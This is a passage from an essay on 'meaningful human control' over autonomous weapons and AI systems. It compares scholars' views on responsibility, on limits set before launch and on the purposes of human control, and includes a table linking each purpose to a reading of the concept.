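Some researchers who applied the idea to driving accept this connection. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) quotes a 2018 paper by Calvert and colleagues on lorries travelling in convoy, which links drivers' responsibility to how far the vehicle responds to their intentions. Miller instead divides responsibility among people. In Miller's view, if a weapon kills civilians because it was unpredictable, the commanders who deployed it knowing this are responsible, and designers, manufacturers and operators who also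 knew share the responsibility.

Veluwenkamp doubts that a system's response to intentions is the right thing to measure, because intentions can rest on mistakes. If a driver fails to notice a cyclist and believes the road is clear, a car that perfectly follows the driver's intention will hit the cyclist. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should respond to normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something. The cyclist's presence is a reason to brake whether or not the driver has noticed.

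This also makes it hard to grade responsibility by how well a system responds to reasons. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same reason to protect the cyclist, so the car's response to that reason cannot show whether the driver or the engineer is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to settle responsibility by the tracing condition alone, which identifies the people to whom the system's actions can be traced.

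The best reply to the argument from responsibility is that blame comes in degrees only above a minimum level of control. Veluwenkamp notes that theories of this kind require "a certain level of control" before a person is responsible at all. Someone acting under hypnosis doesn't have it. Above that level, people can deserve more or less blame, depending on what they knew and could have done. Sharing the blame doesn't remove the need for a minimum. If ten people each know a tenth of what they would need to foresee an accident, and never speak to one another, none of them could have foreseen it.

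### Limits set before launch

Wood objects to one particular cut-off, the demand for human control over "individual attacks", which he calls a "ban in disguise". If it means that a person must be involved during each attack, it rules out every weapon that operates with nobody in or on the loop. ("Disguise" is a little unfair to Human Rights Watch, which has openly said that requiring meaningful human control amounts to a ban.)

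Wood argues that people exercise meaningful human control through the limits they set before launch. He describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers probably aren't. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon strikes. Each restriction reduces the number of things that could go wrong.

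Wood calls a system "will-extending" if people who understand it use it to carry out what they have already decided, and "will-offloading" if people let it replace their own judgement. His main example of will-offloading is software that recommends targets, because people who trust it may adopt its recommendations. On this view, an officer who approves every strike can have less control than a commander who launches a weapon and cannot call it back, the opposite of what terms like "in the loop" suggest.

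Wood's theory has both a minimum and a scale. Users must understand a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and their control tightens as they add restrictions. But the minimum seems very low. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful human control over it and is merely using it with criminal negligence. If that much control is enough, the requirement will exclude few weapons, and other laws will have to protect the people on the ground.

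Wood also assumes that governments act in good faith, because he thinks no rule would matter otherwise. Yet the history of Patriot suggests that officials can erode human control without intending to break the rules.

Schraagen, who studies how people work with machines, bases a similar view on human limitations. Time pressure, fatigue and lost skills can leave the person at the console with very little control, as the Patriot crews' experience suggests. He compares blaming that person to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by how the hospital organises its work.

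Like Ekelhof, he would have humans exercise control mainly through earlier decisions about what a weapon should do and within what limits. For moving or unexpected targets, he cites Cummings's proposal to certify weapons if rigorous tests show that they outperform humans in similar circumstances. This proposal still needs a cut-off, but for machine performance rather than human control.

Eggert objects that controlling a weapon before activation does not show that people need no control afterwards. Schraagen agrees that some weapons should allow intervention, but says that if a weapon behaves unexpectedly, its makers cannot have tested it properly. Yet he also writes that conditions in war often differ from those in tests, so even a properly tested weapon might behave unexpectedly. That is a good reason to let people stop a weapon whenever there is time to do so.

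### Whether the purpose decides the reading

Some of these disagreements may arise because people want human control for different purposes. Schraagen asks "to what end" people want it. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that policymakers need a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control over AI. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where she works, the taxonomy should cover the purposes of human involvement as well as its types and targets.

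The table shows how the purpose can affect the choice between a cut-off and a scale.

| Purpose | What people need | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The arrangement that causes the least harm, even if it gives people a small role | Scale, with the best amount possibly well below the maximum |
| Responsibility | Someone who understands enough to answer for the result | Minimum, with degrees above it |
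| Dignity | A person who makes the decision to kill | Cut-off |
| Consent or challenge | Enough information for those affected to agree or object | Minimum of information |
| Public trust | Visible human involvement | Either, since appearances may be enough |

If the purpose of human control is safety, the ship's gun does well, because a crew member who hesitated or wrongly stopped it could let a missile through. Responsibility depends on whether someone understood the gun's limits before switching it on. Dignity matters less here because the gun fires at missiles, but it would matter a great deal if the search drone attacked people. The same score for time to intervene could therefore be acceptable for one purpose and far too low for another.

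Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control by its purpose, which is moral responsibility. On his definition, a person has meaningful human control over a system in a given context if they have the kind of control that makes them morally responsible for it. This implies a minimum, because someone with too little control to be responsible does not have meaningful human control. If the purpose were safety, control too weak to make someone responsible could still be useful if it prevented some accidents.

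But two people with the same purpose, such as safety, can still choose different readings. A designer comparing prototypes needs to know which one causes fewer accidents. A regulator can use the same measurements but needs a cut-off to decide whether the better one is safe enough to sell.

They would also have to agree on whose control they mean and what it covers. Control might belong to a designer, an operator, a government or a person the system affects, and it might cover the training data, the system's inputs, its outputs or where it may be used. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and a well-trained employee reviews the decision carefully. The employee may have enough control to be responsible for the result. But if the purpose of control is to let the applicant challenge the decision, the applicant needs control too, and she has very little if the bank won't tell her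 why it rejected her.
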